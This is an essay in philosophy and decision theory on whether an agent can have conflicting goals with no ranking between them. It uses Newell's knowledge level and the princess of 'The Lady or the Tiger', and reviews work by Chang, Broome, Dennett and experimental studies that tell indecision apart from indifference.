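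Chang doubts that this explains every case. In her chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, she asks whether there is always a precise truth, which we are just too stupid to discover, about whether one more dollar of salary would make banking a better career than interior design. The editors add that friends and experts couldn't tell us whether patriotic duties matter more than duties to a parent. These replies appeal to plausibility, and someone who believes in hidden rankings can accept that many of them are very hard to discover.

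A rule described by Cailloux and Destercke is a better reply, at least about preferences. Suppose an agent scores options on three criteria, and counts one option as at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two or more criteria and isn't behind by two points or more on any. Compare (0, 0, 2) with (1, 1, 0). The first option is ahead on only one criterion, and the second is two points behind on the third, so the rule doesn't count either as at least as good as the other. Someone who knew the rule perfectly would find no hidden ranking of the pair, because the rule doesn't produce one.

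They contrast this with an observer who has been told only that a person prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0). If a criterion on which two options score the same doesn't affect how they compare, the observer can infer that the person also prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0). The observer can't tell how the person ranks (1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2), though the person may know.

An unranked pair doesn't have to come from ignorance, although a particular person who says "I can't tell" may be ignorant of something. Newell's conclusion requires only that unranked pairs without ignorance are possible, so an objector would have to show that every apparently unranked pair has a hidden ranking.

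### What relation holds between unranked options

Even if the donor has no hidden ranking, it is unclear how X and Y are related. Philosophers who discuss this mostly ask which option is better, not which one someone prefers, but their accounts can be applied to preferences too. The accounts differ over whether an observer who listed the donor's goals and found no ranking of X and Y would have missed a fact about her.

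Raz accepted the small-improvement argument's conclusion that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good, and he held that there is no further relation to find. If the same is true of the donor's preferences, the observer hasn't missed anything. Raz also thought that some incomparability is part of what we value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz held that people capable of companionship don't rank it against money, not even above it. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person has joined.

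Incomparability also requires more than the lack of a common unit. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, points out that we can rank things by importance without being able to measure the distances between them. The princess could have put her lover's life first without being able to say how much more it mattered to her than her jealousy. An agent may have ranked two goals even if they are very different in kind.

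Chang herself thinks X and Y may be related in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. She compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and they worked in such different fields that calling them exactly equal seems wrong. To show that we can still compare them, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. That last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, and Chang thinks that one small difference, in a single respect, can't make a comparable pair of such different artists incomparable. If so, we can work back up the series and conclude that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too.

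Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, suspects that this argument is a sorites, like the argument that a single grain of sand is a heap because removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. Each step seems plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow if "comparable" is vague.

If Chang is right, our observer has missed something, because "on a par" describes a positive relation between the gifts. But adding it to the description wouldn't help anyone predict the donor's choice, because parity doesn't favour either gift. (Chang thinks that the donor could give herself a new reason by committing herself to one of them.)

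Broome thinks we don't need a fourth relation, because "better than" is vague. He illustrates this with "redder than". In a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple, pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange and bluish purple definitely isn't, but for some colours in between there is no definite answer. Broome uses a theory on which a vague expression has many acceptable precise meanings, called sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them.

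Applied to the donor, every sharpening ranks X and Y somehow, but different sharpenings rank them differently. It is definitely true that she prefers one or ranks them equal, yet none of these possibilities is definitely true by itself. Steps 1 and 3 of the small-improvement argument aren't definitely true either. The observer hasn't missed a fact, because no fact makes one sharpening the right one. (Some philosophers think that vagueness is itself ignorance of a sharp boundary, which would bring back the hidden ranking.)

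Broome once argued that vagueness leaves no room for the kind of incomparability Raz described. His argument relied on his "collapsing principle": if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now accepts a counterexample from Elson, who prefers to take his holidays in large countries and doesn't care about size beyond that. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, and France is not definitely not better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better, which could be true only if France were definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

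Broome still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases, but he puts more weight on an argument about degrees. He uses the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student in occupied France, who must choose between caring for his mother and leaving to join the Free French in Britain. As the journey gets safer, the case for leaving seems to get steadily stronger, even while neither choice is definitely better. Vagueness can explain this, because leaving comes out better on more and more of the sharpenings, the ways of making "better" precise. Broome says this would be harder to explain if the options were simply incomparable.

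Williams builds on Broome's view and treats conflict as a case of indeterminacy, meaning that there is no fact about how much weight each value should get. Suppose that the weight on the arts could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest going to the homeless. The overall values of the three gifts are then:

| Weight on the arts | X | X⁺ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
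| 0.6 | 6 | 6.6 | 4 |

At a weight of 0.4, Y is better than both arts gifts, and at 0.6 it is worse than both. Improving X to X⁺ breaks the tie at 0.5 but doesn't make the arts gift better at every weight in the range. That would take an arts score above 15, since 0.4 × 15 = 6. The example also illustrates Broome's degrees. An arts gift that scores 8 beats Y only at weights above about 0.56, while one that scores 12 beats it above about 0.45.

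Someone who agrees with Raz could use the same table against Chang's series of sculptors. Suppose the donor prefers one gift to another only when every weight favours it. She then prefers Y to an arts gift that scores 6, because even at the most favourable weight, that gift is worth only 3.6 against Y's 4. An arts gift that scores 7 is worth 4.2 at that weight, so it is incomparable with Y. One extra point in a single respect has made a comparable pair incomparable, which Chang says can't happen.

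Chang's main objection to explaining hard choices as vagueness or indeterminacy is that we can settle a borderline case by decree. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can decide to call him bald, and there is nothing left to argue about. But if someone can't choose between banking and interior design, declaring that banking is better doesn't settle whether it is.

Williams replies that Chang's borderline cases are too trivial to show this. He imagines a woman, Alpha, who will step into a machine that scrambles her mind and body so thoroughly that there is no fact about whether the person who steps out, Omega, is still her. Someone offers Alpha a holiday now in return for hard labour by Omega later. The deal is fair if Omega is Alpha, but a terrible thing to do to Omega if she is somebody else. Even though the case is indeterminate, Alpha can't make the deal acceptable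 by declaring that Omega will be her, and deciding by coin toss would be callous.

Chang denies that the stakes matter. She says a teacher who arbitrarily declares one of two very different finger paintings more beautiful hasn't settled which one is, even though hardly anything depends on it. But Alpha's case shows that some indeterminate questions stay open after a decree, so Chang can't rule out indeterminacy just because hard choices stay open too. It is less clear whether indeterminacy also explains the finger paintings.

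If Williams's account is right about the donor, she has no single weight, so an observer who recorded her whole range of weights would miss no fact about how she ranks the gifts. Isaac Levi's theory of choice uses such ranges to work out which options an agent might still choose. The observer could predict that she would choose Y over an arts gift that scored 6, and an arts gift that scored 16 over Y, but could not predict her choice between X and Y.

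## Whether a fuller description would remove the gap

Unlike a donor who has no single weight for the arts, the princess may have a settled preference. Perhaps she has always loved her courtier more than she hates the lady, and Stockton doesn't tell us. Newell's description would then leave the choice of door open only because it omits this preference.

### The case against Newell

Our ignorance of what the princess prefers doesn't show that she has no preference, just as Stockton's silence about her age doesn't show that she has no age. He hides her preference on purpose, because his ending depends on it. Some of what he does reveal suggests that she has one, since by the day of the trial she has made up her mind and signals without hesitating.

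Newell described goal preferences, which could settle which door the princess chooses. If she would rather have her lover alive and married than dead, that preference removes the tiger's door from her selected set. Newell wrote that we couldn't determine which door she chose from a model containing her complete knowledge. He didn't mention her complete goal preferences, and a critic can reply that including them would settle her choice.

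Decision theory makes the objection more general, since a utility function can represent any preferences that are complete and transitive. The princess's utility function needs only two numbers, say 1 for the outcome she prefers and 0 for the other, and the critic doesn't have to know which outcome gets the 1.

Basden adds that we often know enough about someone's character to form an expectation. We would expect the lady if we knew the princess was self-giving, and the tiger if we knew she was proud or jealous. Stockton also asks his readers to judge the question as it would look to a hot-blooded, half-barbaric princess, not as if the choice were their own. This is awkward for Newell, whose observer predicts by adopting the agent's goals and working out what to do. A mild-mannered reader who did that might adopt both of the princess's goals and still get their relative strength wrong.

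All this is a good case against using the story as evidence, since we can't tell from it whether the princess ranks her goals. Newell was too quick to deny that the failure lay in his model. But his argument requires only that an agent could have conflicting goals and no ranking of them. The theorem about utility functions can't rule out such an agent, because it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete. Basden's descriptions of her character don't help much either, because calling the princess loving and jealous just restates her two goals. To predict which door she would choose, we would have to know whether she was more jealous or more loving, and the dispute is about whether she has any such preference between her goals.

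### Before and after she decides

Newell replied that the dilemma is the princess's own. On the night she learns the secret of the doors, she has as much access to her own mind as anyone could have, and she still can't decide. If the only problem were that outsiders lacked a fact about her, we might expect her to have no trouble deciding.

That reply is suggestive but not decisive, because people can have preferences they haven't noticed. The woman who always volunteered for solitary jobs preferred working alone before she realised it. The princess might likewise take several nights to discover what she had wanted from the start.

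Her resolve at the trial doesn't support the critic either. By then she intends to point to a particular door, and Newell can accept that an observer who knew of this intention could predict her signal. But she formed the intention by deliberating, and didn't have it on the first night. The dispute is about whether her knowledge and goals that night determined which intention she would form. Her final choice doesn't show that she already ranked one door above the other, just as a coin landing heads doesn't show that it was biased towards heads.

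Some philosophers argue that an agent without a complete ranking is open to a money pump, a sequence of acceptable offers that leaves it worse off than it could have been. If they are right, the princess ought to have a complete ranking, but she may still lack one.

### Newell's footnote on utility functions

Newell answered the decision theorists in his footnote about utility functions. He wrote that such functions seem to determine every action only because they give the agent preferences that "directly specify all action selections over all combinations of task states". In his view, this abandons the attempt to connect actions with goals through knowledge.

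Suppose ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is raining and whether she has a parcel, affect how the traveller gets to the station. They combine into 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of morning. Someone makes a table that lists "taxi" or "bicycle" for each kind, and gives the listed choice a utility of 1 and the other 0. If the entries are right, the table predicts her choice every time. But if we ask why she takes the taxi on a certain kind of wet morning, we can only point to the word "taxi" in that row.

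Now a bus company opens a new route past the postbox. The table is useless for predicting whether she will take the bus, because it has no entries for buses. Someone who knew only that she wanted to catch the train, post the parcel and stay dry could predict that she would take it, provided that she knew about the bus and it reached the station in time.

### Preferences read off the act

A preference that we infer only from the choice itself has the same defect, because it just restates the choice. If the lady comes out of the door, we say that the princess must have preferred her lover's life to her rival's defeat. If the tiger comes out, we say that she must have preferred the reverse. Either explanation fits its outcome, but we couldn't have said the day before which one would apply. Recording which door she chose takes one bit of information, and so does recording which outcome she ranked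 higher, so a ranking inferred from the choice adds no information.

When an agent chooses repeatedly, we can count how many possible records of its choices a hypothesis excludes. Suppose the traveller has a parcel to post on each of ten wet mornings, and takes either the taxi or the bicycle each time. There are 1,024 possible records of what she did.

| Hypothesis about her preferences | Records it allows, out of 1,024 |
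|---|---|
| Each morning she prefers whatever she then chooses | 1,024 |
| She takes the taxi if the rain is heavier than some fixed amount | 11 |
| She always prefers staying dry to posting the parcel | 1 |

(The second figure assumes that the rain is different on each morning. The fixed amount can then fall below all ten values, above all ten, or in one of the nine spaces between them.)

The first hypothesis predicts nothing because it can't be wrong, while the second can be wrong in 1,013 ways. If she cycles in 1, 2 and 3 millimetres of rain and takes the taxi in 6 and 9, her limit lies between 3 and 6. We can then predict that she will take the taxi at 7 millimetres and cycle at 2, but we can't predict what she will do at 4. If she then cycles in 8 millimetres, we have to give up the hypothesis or find a reason, such as a taxi strike, that we have separate evidence for.

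An observer can use a preference to predict an agent's choices because it stays the same from one choice to the next. Newell relied on this stability for goals in general. He said an agent's goals are internal to it but fairly stable, so an observer can infer them from behaviour, and that adults can sometimes simply say what their goals are. He needed some such condition because his definition of knowledge lets an observer ascribe to the agent whatever knowledge makes its behaviour follow. Basden repeats Gaines's complaint that Newell's notions of rationality, goals and knowledge are circularly derivable from one another. An observer who may revise the goals after every act can always make all three fit what the agent did.

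### A utility function with two trade-offs

The criticism in Newell's footnote is fair for the table of 1,024 mornings but much less so for a utility function built from a few stable trade-offs, because such a function can predict a choice that the agent has never faced.

Suppose we have watched the traveller for a year, and she has never had to choose between a soaking and an unposted parcel. But she has traded each against delay. She once accepted a 15-minute delay to avoid a soaking, and on another day got soaked rather than accept a delay of 25 minutes. She has gone 10 minutes out of her way to post a parcel, but wouldn't go 14. So a soaking is as bad for her as a delay of between 15 and 25 minutes, and an unposted parcel is as bad as a delay of between 10 and 14.

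On the wet morning, she can catch the train by taxi or bicycle, but she can't post the parcel if she takes the taxi, and she will get soaked if she cycles. For her, leaving the parcel unposted is as bad as losing at most 14 minutes, and getting soaked is as bad as losing at least 15. We can therefore predict that she will take the taxi, although we couldn't rank the two options from her list of goals and she has never compared them directly.

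This function also works for the new bus. If the bus keeps her dry, stops at the postbox and makes her 8 minutes late, its total is 8 minutes, which is less than the taxi's 10 to 14. We expect her to take it if and only if she knows about it. Her actions still depend on her goals and knowledge, as Newell wanted. We have added only a pair of goal preferences with numbers attached, and he had already allowed goal preferences.

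The calculation assumes that her losses add up, that one parcel matters about as much as another, and that she is no more hurried than usual. Basden reports Dietterich's warning that small errors about an agent's goals can turn into large errors of prediction. In this case, if our evidence had shown only that a soaking was as bad as 13 to 25 minutes, the two ranges would have overlapped, and we couldn't have predicted what she would do.

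Dennett's criterion for a real pattern distinguishes the two kinds of function. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) considers how much information it takes to transmit a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, and Dennett calls this list the bit map. If the picture consists mostly of black and white bars, a shorter message can describe the bars (ten black dots, then ten white, and so on) and list the exceptions. Under Dennett's criterion, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

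The table of mornings is a bit map of the traveller's behaviour. The two trade-offs are a far shorter description, and if they fit her choices, she has a real pattern of preference by Dennett's criterion. We have only one choice by the princess and no record of similar ones, so a ranking of her goals would be no shorter than a description of the choice itself.

So a critic who finds stable trade-offs in an agent's other choices has shown that the gap came from an incomplete description. But the method needs something that the agent will trade against both goals. For the traveller, this was delay. It is hard to think of an equivalent for the princess, who might refuse to weigh any amount of gold against her lover's life. The same is true of Raz's spouses, who won't rank companionship against money at all. A common measure is most likely to be missing in conflicts like the princess's.

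### What would show that she had no preference

The princess might have a preference she hasn't noticed, so neither her saying "I don't know" on the first night nor her agonising would show that she has none. Experimenters can offer people the same choice more than once, but the cleanest test is imaginary. Suppose we could return her to the first night a hundred times, with the same knowledge and goals, and change only details that have nothing to do with what she wants. In half the runs we swap what is behind the doors. We also vary whether she pictures the fangs or the wedding last before falling asleep.

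If she sends her lover to the lady in every run, whichever door the lady is behind, she has a ranking or something equivalent. If she points to the right-hand door every time, her behaviour is regular but doesn't show a preference about what happens to him. If she spares him whenever the fangs came last and condemns him whenever the wedding did, her goals didn't determine her choice. A critic could say that she had a different preference in each run, but that saves the objection by going back to the hypothesis that allowed all 1,024 records.

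The result would still be hard to interpret if the princess began every run without ranking the doors, yet reliably came to prefer the lady's door because of how her memory and imagination work. We could say she preferred that door all along only if a preference is just a disposition to choose, rather than a judgement that explains the choice.

The first definition closes Newell's gap, at least for a deterministic agent, because such an agent is always disposed to do whatever it does. But it does so by relabelling the causes of the agent's behaviour as preferences. The princess who always points right now has a preference for pointing right, and anything else in her brain that affects her hand also becomes part of what she wants. Newell's description was useful because it left those other causes out.

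With a simple program, we can read the code instead of imagining reruns. Suppose a program has two goals and contains nothing that compares them. When it can't achieve both, it acts on the one whose name comes first alphabetically. Its author knows all its goals and hasn't overlooked any preference between them. Renaming one of the goals can reverse the choice, even though the program still pursues the same states of affairs, which counts against saying that it prefers goals with names early in the alphabet. A fuller description that includes the names does predict what the program will do, but the names are labels in its memory and belong to the symbol level.

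The program is enough to support Newell's claim about what is possible. But it is not evidence about the princess. She may have had a ranking, so critics are right to say that her case is open.

### Two interpretations of one person

Both sides so far assume that there is a fact about whether the agent has a ranking. Dennett's work suggests a third position, that the gap lies in how we interpret the agent. To take his intentional stance is to treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Newell thought that he and Dennett were trying to characterise exactly the same class of systems, and that rationality played the same central role in both accounts.

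In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman, Ella. They agree about the general shape of her beliefs and desires but not about every detail, and each expects to be wrong some of the time. Their predictions occasionally differ, sometimes about serious matters. For example, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

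Even if she does, Dennett denies that this shows Brown understood her and Jones didn't. Jones can attribute his failure to noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. Over many predictions, each may be right in some of the cases where they disagree, with no pattern that would let either improve his account. Dennett thinks there may then be no deeper fact that settles which of them has described her real beliefs.

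He contrasts this with the philosopher Donald Davidson's milder view, which compares rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Utility functions that differ only in their end points are similar, since they imply the same choices. Brown and Jones, however, disagree about what Ella will do.

Brown might say that the princess prefers saving her lover's life, and Jones that she prefers keeping him from her rival. Suppose both accounts fit the rest of her life equally well. Neither description has a gap, because each implies which door she will choose. But on Dennett's view, there might be no answer as to which preference she really has.

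Some invented figures help show how this bears on Newell. Suppose Brown and Jones each make 100 yes-or-no predictions about the princess. They agree on 88, and 84 of those turn out right. They disagree on the other 12, and each is right about six, so each gets 90 out of 100 right. A third observer ascribes the same goals to the princess without ranking them, and makes a prediction only where the ranking makes no difference. If those are the 88 cases on which Brown and Jones agree, the third observer gets 84 of them right, or about 95 per cent.

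The third observer can point out that Brown and Jones each did no better than a coin in the disputed cases. Two people who always give opposite answers to yes-or-no questions can't both beat chance, and if one of them did, he would have the better account. Since neither ranking improved the predictions, we have no reason to ascribe either, which leaves Newell's description with its gap. This argument works for two doors. But Dennett's position is strongest when there are more than two possible outcomes, because both observers could then beat chance while disagreeing, and each might have found a real pattern that the other missed.

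He doesn't think every interpretation is acceptable. If an observer explains Ella's pulling the trigger by saying that she mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and then needs another odd belief to explain that one, the interpretation has failed. He also concedes that in the last moments before the shot, the evidence would shift sharply towards Brown. The evidence about the princess would shift in the same way as her hand began to move. But an observer who tracked such details early enough to use them would no longer be predicting from beliefs and desires. Newell took a similar view of the princess, leaving her act to a lower level of description.

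Dennett also describes two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do but interpret it as two different Turing machines, which are idealised computers. Each counts some of its behaviour as errors, but they disagree about which. He thinks the question of which machine it really is has no answer. So competing interpretations can arise for computers too, even when everyone can predict what will happen. Newell's gap, by contrast, is a failure of prediction, and an observer could face it even if nobody offered a competing interpretation.

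### Whether levels are real

Newell thought he and Dennett disagreed about whether the levels are real. As Newell read him, Dennett made the levels depend on the observer, while Newell held that they exist as much as anything does. We can consider the mass of any object and ignore its colour, but Newell had argued from circuits that a level applies only to special systems. Which levels there are therefore depends partly on nature.

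Dennett responded to Newell in *Is there an Autonomous 'Knowledge Level'?* (1986), and Newell commented on Dennett in *The intentional stance and the knowledge level* (1988). Few others joined the debate. Basden's retrospective quotes a late remark by Newell that no one had taken seriously the proposition that the knowledge level "was not invented". Basden took it seriously, but found that Newell hadn't justified it.

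In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett calls his own position mild realism and attributes the "in the eye of the beholder" view to another philosopher, Richard Rorty. He illustrates his position with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. In principle, a huge arrangement of these cells could work as a computer that plays chess. Someone who knew the rule could calculate every future state of the grid, trillions of cells at a time, but an observer who recognised the chess player could predict its next move by looking for a good one. That observer has found a pattern that existed before anyone noticed it.

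Young and West (2018), in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, still see a clear contrast between Dennett and Newell. They find Dennett unwilling to commit fully on whether beliefs exist, and they praise Newell for avoiding the difficulty by treating the knowledge level as real. (They also quote Newell as if he thought the intentional stance "unalterably separated from the physical", but he was describing an older doctrine that he credited Dennett with dropping.) They defend Newell's realism by reading him as a pragmatist, for whom a concept is real if it has practical effects. On their reading, the knowledge level is real within boundary conditions, the circumstances in which a system works consistently and predictably.

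That defence brings Newell closer to Dennett than they suggest, since both would then judge a description largely by how well it works. It also fits the arena quite well, because the lover's predictable walk to the right-hand door falls within the boundary conditions, while the princess's choice may fall outside them. But Newell's own argument was about which systems a level can describe, and he used usefulness only as a supporting point.

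The dispute about the princess remains open even though the level is real, because two descriptions at a real level can fit the same agent equally well. Newell's definition of knowledge as whatever makes behaviour computable allows this. When he supposed that an observer had ascribed knowledge and goals correctly, he meant only that the agent behaves as if it had them. To say that the dilemma is the princess's, he must also claim that some ascriptions of goals and preferences to her are simply wrong.

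Kirsh defended a claim of this kind about knowledge. He considered the objection that observers can interpret the same system differently, with no standard, even in principle, for deciding between their interpretations. He answered that robustness is the test of what is real, and argued that states of knowledge could be as robust as any states in science. If preferences can pass a similar test, the traveller's do, because the figures we inferred from delays and detours also predict her choices about taxis and buses. A ranking that we ascribe to the princess only after the door has opened does not pass the test.

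## Telling indecision from indifference in observed choices

The princess chose only once, and an observer learns very little from one choice about how someone ranks her options, especially if she had to pick something. Suppose a donor must send a box to either an arts charity or a shelter, and she sends it to the shelter. The observer would see the same choice whether she prefers the shelter, ranks the two equally and picked one at random, or cannot rank them and picked one because the van was waiting.

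Economists who infer preferences from choices would usually record, after she chose the shelter, that she preferred it. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, disputed the common belief that preferences inferred from choices must be complete. They showed that watching someone choose from several menus (sets of options) may reveal whether she can't rank two options or ranks them equally.

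### Choices from several menus

Economists use the weak axiom of revealed preference to check whether choices could come from a complete ranking. It applies to all the options an agent is willing to choose from each menu, since there may be several. If she is willing to choose x when y is available, the axiom requires her to be willing to choose x from any menu that contains it and from which she is willing to choose y. She has treated x as at least as good as y, so if y is good enough to choose, x must be too.

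Eliaz and Ok weakened this requirement. Suppose the agent is willing to choose y and w from a menu that also contains x. Under the weak axiom, she must also be willing to choose x if she was ever willing to choose it when either y or w was available. Under Eliaz and Ok's version, this follows only if she was willing to choose x when y was available and also when w was available. An agent with a complete ranking chooses only options that tie for first place, so if x ties with one of them, it ties with them all. But an agent with an incomplete ranking may choose any undominated option, and x could be incomparable with y and still worse than w.

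Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) give an example with three options in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, and the gifts from the small-improvement argument fit it exactly. X and X⁺ both go to the arts charity, but X⁺ does slightly more good. Y goes to the shelter. The table lists which gifts three donors would be willing to give from each menu. All three prefer X⁺ to X.

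| Menu | Ranks X and Y equally | Can't rank Y against X or X⁺, and must choose | Can't rank Y against X or X⁺, and may postpone |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | X or Y | X or Y | postpones |
| X, X⁺ | X⁺ | X⁺ | X⁺ |
| X⁺, Y | X⁺ | X⁺ or Y | postpones |
| X, X⁺, Y | X⁺ | X⁺ or Y | postpones |

When the options are X and Y, the indifferent donor behaves just like the undecided donor who must choose. Once X⁺ is available, the indifferent donor always gives X⁺, while the undecided donor sometimes gives Y.

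The undecided donor also breaks the weak axiom. She is willing to give X when Y is available, and she is willing to give Y from the menu of all three, so the axiom requires her to be willing to give X from that menu too. She isn't, because X⁺ is better than X. She satisfies Eliaz and Ok's version of the axiom, because she is never willing to give X when X⁺ is available. No complete ranking could produce her choices, and an observer could discover this from her choices alone.

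Eliaz and Ok count an agent as indifferent between two options only if she prefers the same alternatives to both and ranks the same alternatives below both. The undecided donor prefers X⁺ to X but not to Y, so she is not indifferent between X and Y.

This test works only with a suitable third option. If X⁺ is replaced with an empty box, which the donor likes less than either gift, she is willing to give X or Y whenever they are available and never gives the empty box. By this definition she counts as indifferent between X and Y, even if she can't compare them. Observing more choices from the same menus wouldn't help. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference*, a 2016 article on Eliaz and Ok's theory, explains that their condition on indifference places no further restriction on the choices themselves. An observer who assumes that the donor takes any undominated option can therefore establish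 that she is undecided, but not that she is indifferent. This limitation doesn't weaken Newell's argument, which requires only that indecision be possible.

The table lists every gift a donor would be willing to give, but an observer of one choice sees only one of them. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that without completeness, testing whether choices fit a preference becomes computationally hard and may even require infinitely many observations. Experimenters have therefore looked for ways to let people show more than a single pick.

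### Postponing the choice

The economist Thomas Schelling once went to a bookshop, found two attractive encyclopedias and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) quote this story from earlier psychologists in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*. If Schelling had been indifferent, he could have picked either and avoided another trip. He behaved like the donor in the last column of the table, who chooses only when one option is at least as good as every other.

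In a 2006 experiment, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let subjects commit to a lottery, commit to a sum of cash, or keep both options and choose a week later. Committing earned a small bonus. Someone who preferred one option would commit to it and take the bonus, and someone who was indifferent would also commit, because the bonus would break the tie. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore counted a subject as unable to rank the two if she preferred waiting to having either one with its bonus. But because the delay lasted a week, a person with a complete ranking might also wait to find out whether she was going to need the cash.

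Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran two experiments at the University of St Andrews, in 2013–14 and in 2018. They offered five headsets with similar prices but different strengths. One, for example, was wireless but came from a less familiar brand. Each subject saw all 26 menus of two to five headsets. The final sample included 128 subjects who had to choose from every menu and 154 who could answer "I'm not choosing now".

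At the end, the experimenters drew one menu at random for each subject, who then made a final choice from it. One subject in four won the headset she chose. Winners started with £7 in the earlier experiment and £8 in the later one. A winner who had postponed lost £1 or 50p of this money, and one who switched from an earlier choice lost £4 or £6. Subjects in the earlier experiment could try the headsets on before the final choice, which gave them a reason to wait. Subjects in the later experiment, in 2018, learned nothing new before the final choice but postponed about as often. Over both experiments, 54 of the 154 subjects postponed at least once, and they did so at nearly half of the menus.

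Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared two models. In one, the subject has a complete ranking and always picks the top headset. In the other, her ranking has gaps, and she postpones unless one headset ranks above all the others on the menu. For each subject, they counted how many decisions they would have to change to make each model fit. The complete ranking needed fewer changes for 71 per cent of the subjects who could postpone, and the ranking with gaps for 29 per cent. Among the 54 who actually postponed, the ranking with gaps needed fewer changes for 81 per cent, and fitted 30 per cent perfectly.

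Those last two figures are less impressive than they look. Someone with a complete ranking never needs to postpone, so every postponed choice counts as an error for that model. Someone who postpones at every menu fits the other model perfectly, because that is how a person who ranks no options would behave. Eight subjects postponed at all or almost all of the menus.

Individual choices are better evidence. Call four of the headsets V, W, Y and Z. One subject chose V from a menu of V, W and Y, and chose Z from a menu of Z, W and Y. She postponed when offered V and Z, and again when offered all four. She evidently liked V and Z well enough to choose them, and a menu of two is unlikely to have overwhelmed her. The lack of a ranking between V and Z explains all four decisions.

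If people can't rank some options, forcing them to choose should make them contradict themselves more often. Among people who had to choose, 57 per cent made choices that fitted some complete ranking, compared with 71 per cent of those who could postpone, counting only the choices they made. But people who postpone more have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of simulated random choosers who would have been consistent at the same menus, the two figures became 57 and 61 per cent. In a third experiment, with money lotteries, they found no significant overall difference between the groups.

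A personality questionnaire gives firmer support. Among the subjects who had to choose, 70 per cent of those with the most decisive scores were consistent, compared with 47 per cent of those with the least decisive scores. These subjects all made the same number of choices, 26, so unequal opportunities to be inconsistent can't explain the gap.

### Choosing several options at once

When subjects can choose only one headset, an indifferent subject looks the same as one who prefers the chosen headset. Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, dealt with this by letting people choose as many options from a menu as they liked. Earlier versions of the paper circulated under other titles from 2021. The December 2024 version gives the full design and the counts for each model, which match the percentages in the 2026 summary.

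Gerasimou analysed the choices of 273 people in an experiment run at St Andrews between 2019 and 2021. The options were six pairs of £10 gift cards for supermarkets, coffee shops, a bookshop and restaurants. Each subject saw 50 menus of two, three or four pairs. One group of 138 had to choose at least one pair from every menu, while the other 135 could postpone choosing.

Each subject started with £2.40 and received a pair of cards from one randomly drawn menu. If she had chosen every pair on that menu, chance decided which one she got. If she had chosen only some of them, she then picked one pair, and lost £1.20 if she hadn't chosen it before. Postponing cost 30p, and subjects learned nothing new by waiting. A subject who liked all the pairs equally lost nothing by choosing them all, but one with a favourite risked getting a worse pair.

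Gerasimou compared three models: a complete ranking, which could include ties, and two kinds of ranking with gaps. A subject with gaps might choose every undominated option, or postpone unless something was at least as good as everything else. For each menu, Gerasimou measured the disagreement between a model and a subject as

1 − (number of options in both sets ÷ number of options in either set),

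where one set contains the options she chose and the other the options the model predicts. If the model predicts A and B and she chooses only A, the disagreement is 1 − ½ = ½. A model counted as a good fit if its total over all 50 menus was 5 or less. Simulated subjects who chose at random never got below about 14.

| Best-fitting model | Had to choose | Could postpone | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
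| Complete ranking | 61 | 30 | 91 (33%) |
| Gaps, chooses any undominated option | 16 | 7 | 23 (8%) |
| Gaps, postpones if nothing is best | 0 | 37 | 37 (14%) |
| None of the three | 61 | 61 | 122 (45%) |

About a fifth of the subjects behaved as if they maximised an incomplete preference. Of the 37 in the third row, 30 also had ties in their rankings. These people chose some options together and postponed when offered certain others, as we would expect if indifference and indecision were different states. An undecided person could also choose every option and leave the outcome to chance, and some may have done so. Subjects who couldn't postpone chose every option on 8.5 per cent of menus, compared with 6.9 per cent for those who could.

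Almost half of Gerasimou's subjects fitted none of the three models, all of which assume that preferences are transitive. But *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found departures from completeness and transitivity together in its data on choice under uncertainty. Theories of such choices usually give up only one of the two assumptions. Some of Gerasimou's unclassified subjects may need a theory that gives up both, though others may have chosen carelessly.

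### Skipped questions and changed answers

In all three St Andrews experiments, subjects risked losing money by postponing a choice. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let people skip a question at no cost. More than 1,300 people compared gambles online. Each gamble's payoff depended on whether Merriam-Webster's word of the day on a later date would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was and $14 if it wasn't. Subjects could rank two gambles, say they were indifferent, or say they didn't know.

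Nielsen and Rigotti estimated each person's preferences from her rankings, leaving out any question she had skipped. They then used the estimate to predict her choice in a question she had never seen, and paid her according to that prediction. Guessing could distort the estimate and leave her with a gamble she didn't want.

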